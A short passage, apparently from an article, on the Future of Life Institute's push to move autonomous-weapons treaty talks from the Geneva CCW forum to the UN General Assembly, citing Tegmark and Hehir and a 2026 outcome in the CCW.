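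Tegmark did not say which assembly he meant, but it was presumably the General Assembly. FLI had been sympathetic to moving the talks out of Geneva for years. In its February 2023 newsletter, it welcomed a conference of 33 Latin American and Caribbean states in Costa Rica as a step towards "gradually sidelining" the Geneva forum, and Hehir recommended the General Assembly outright in April 2024. The prediction made then, that Russia would not agree to a treaty in the CCW, held up in November 2026. By calling for negotiations that September, Hehir had supported one more attempt in the CCW, at a conference that had to decide the next step anyway.
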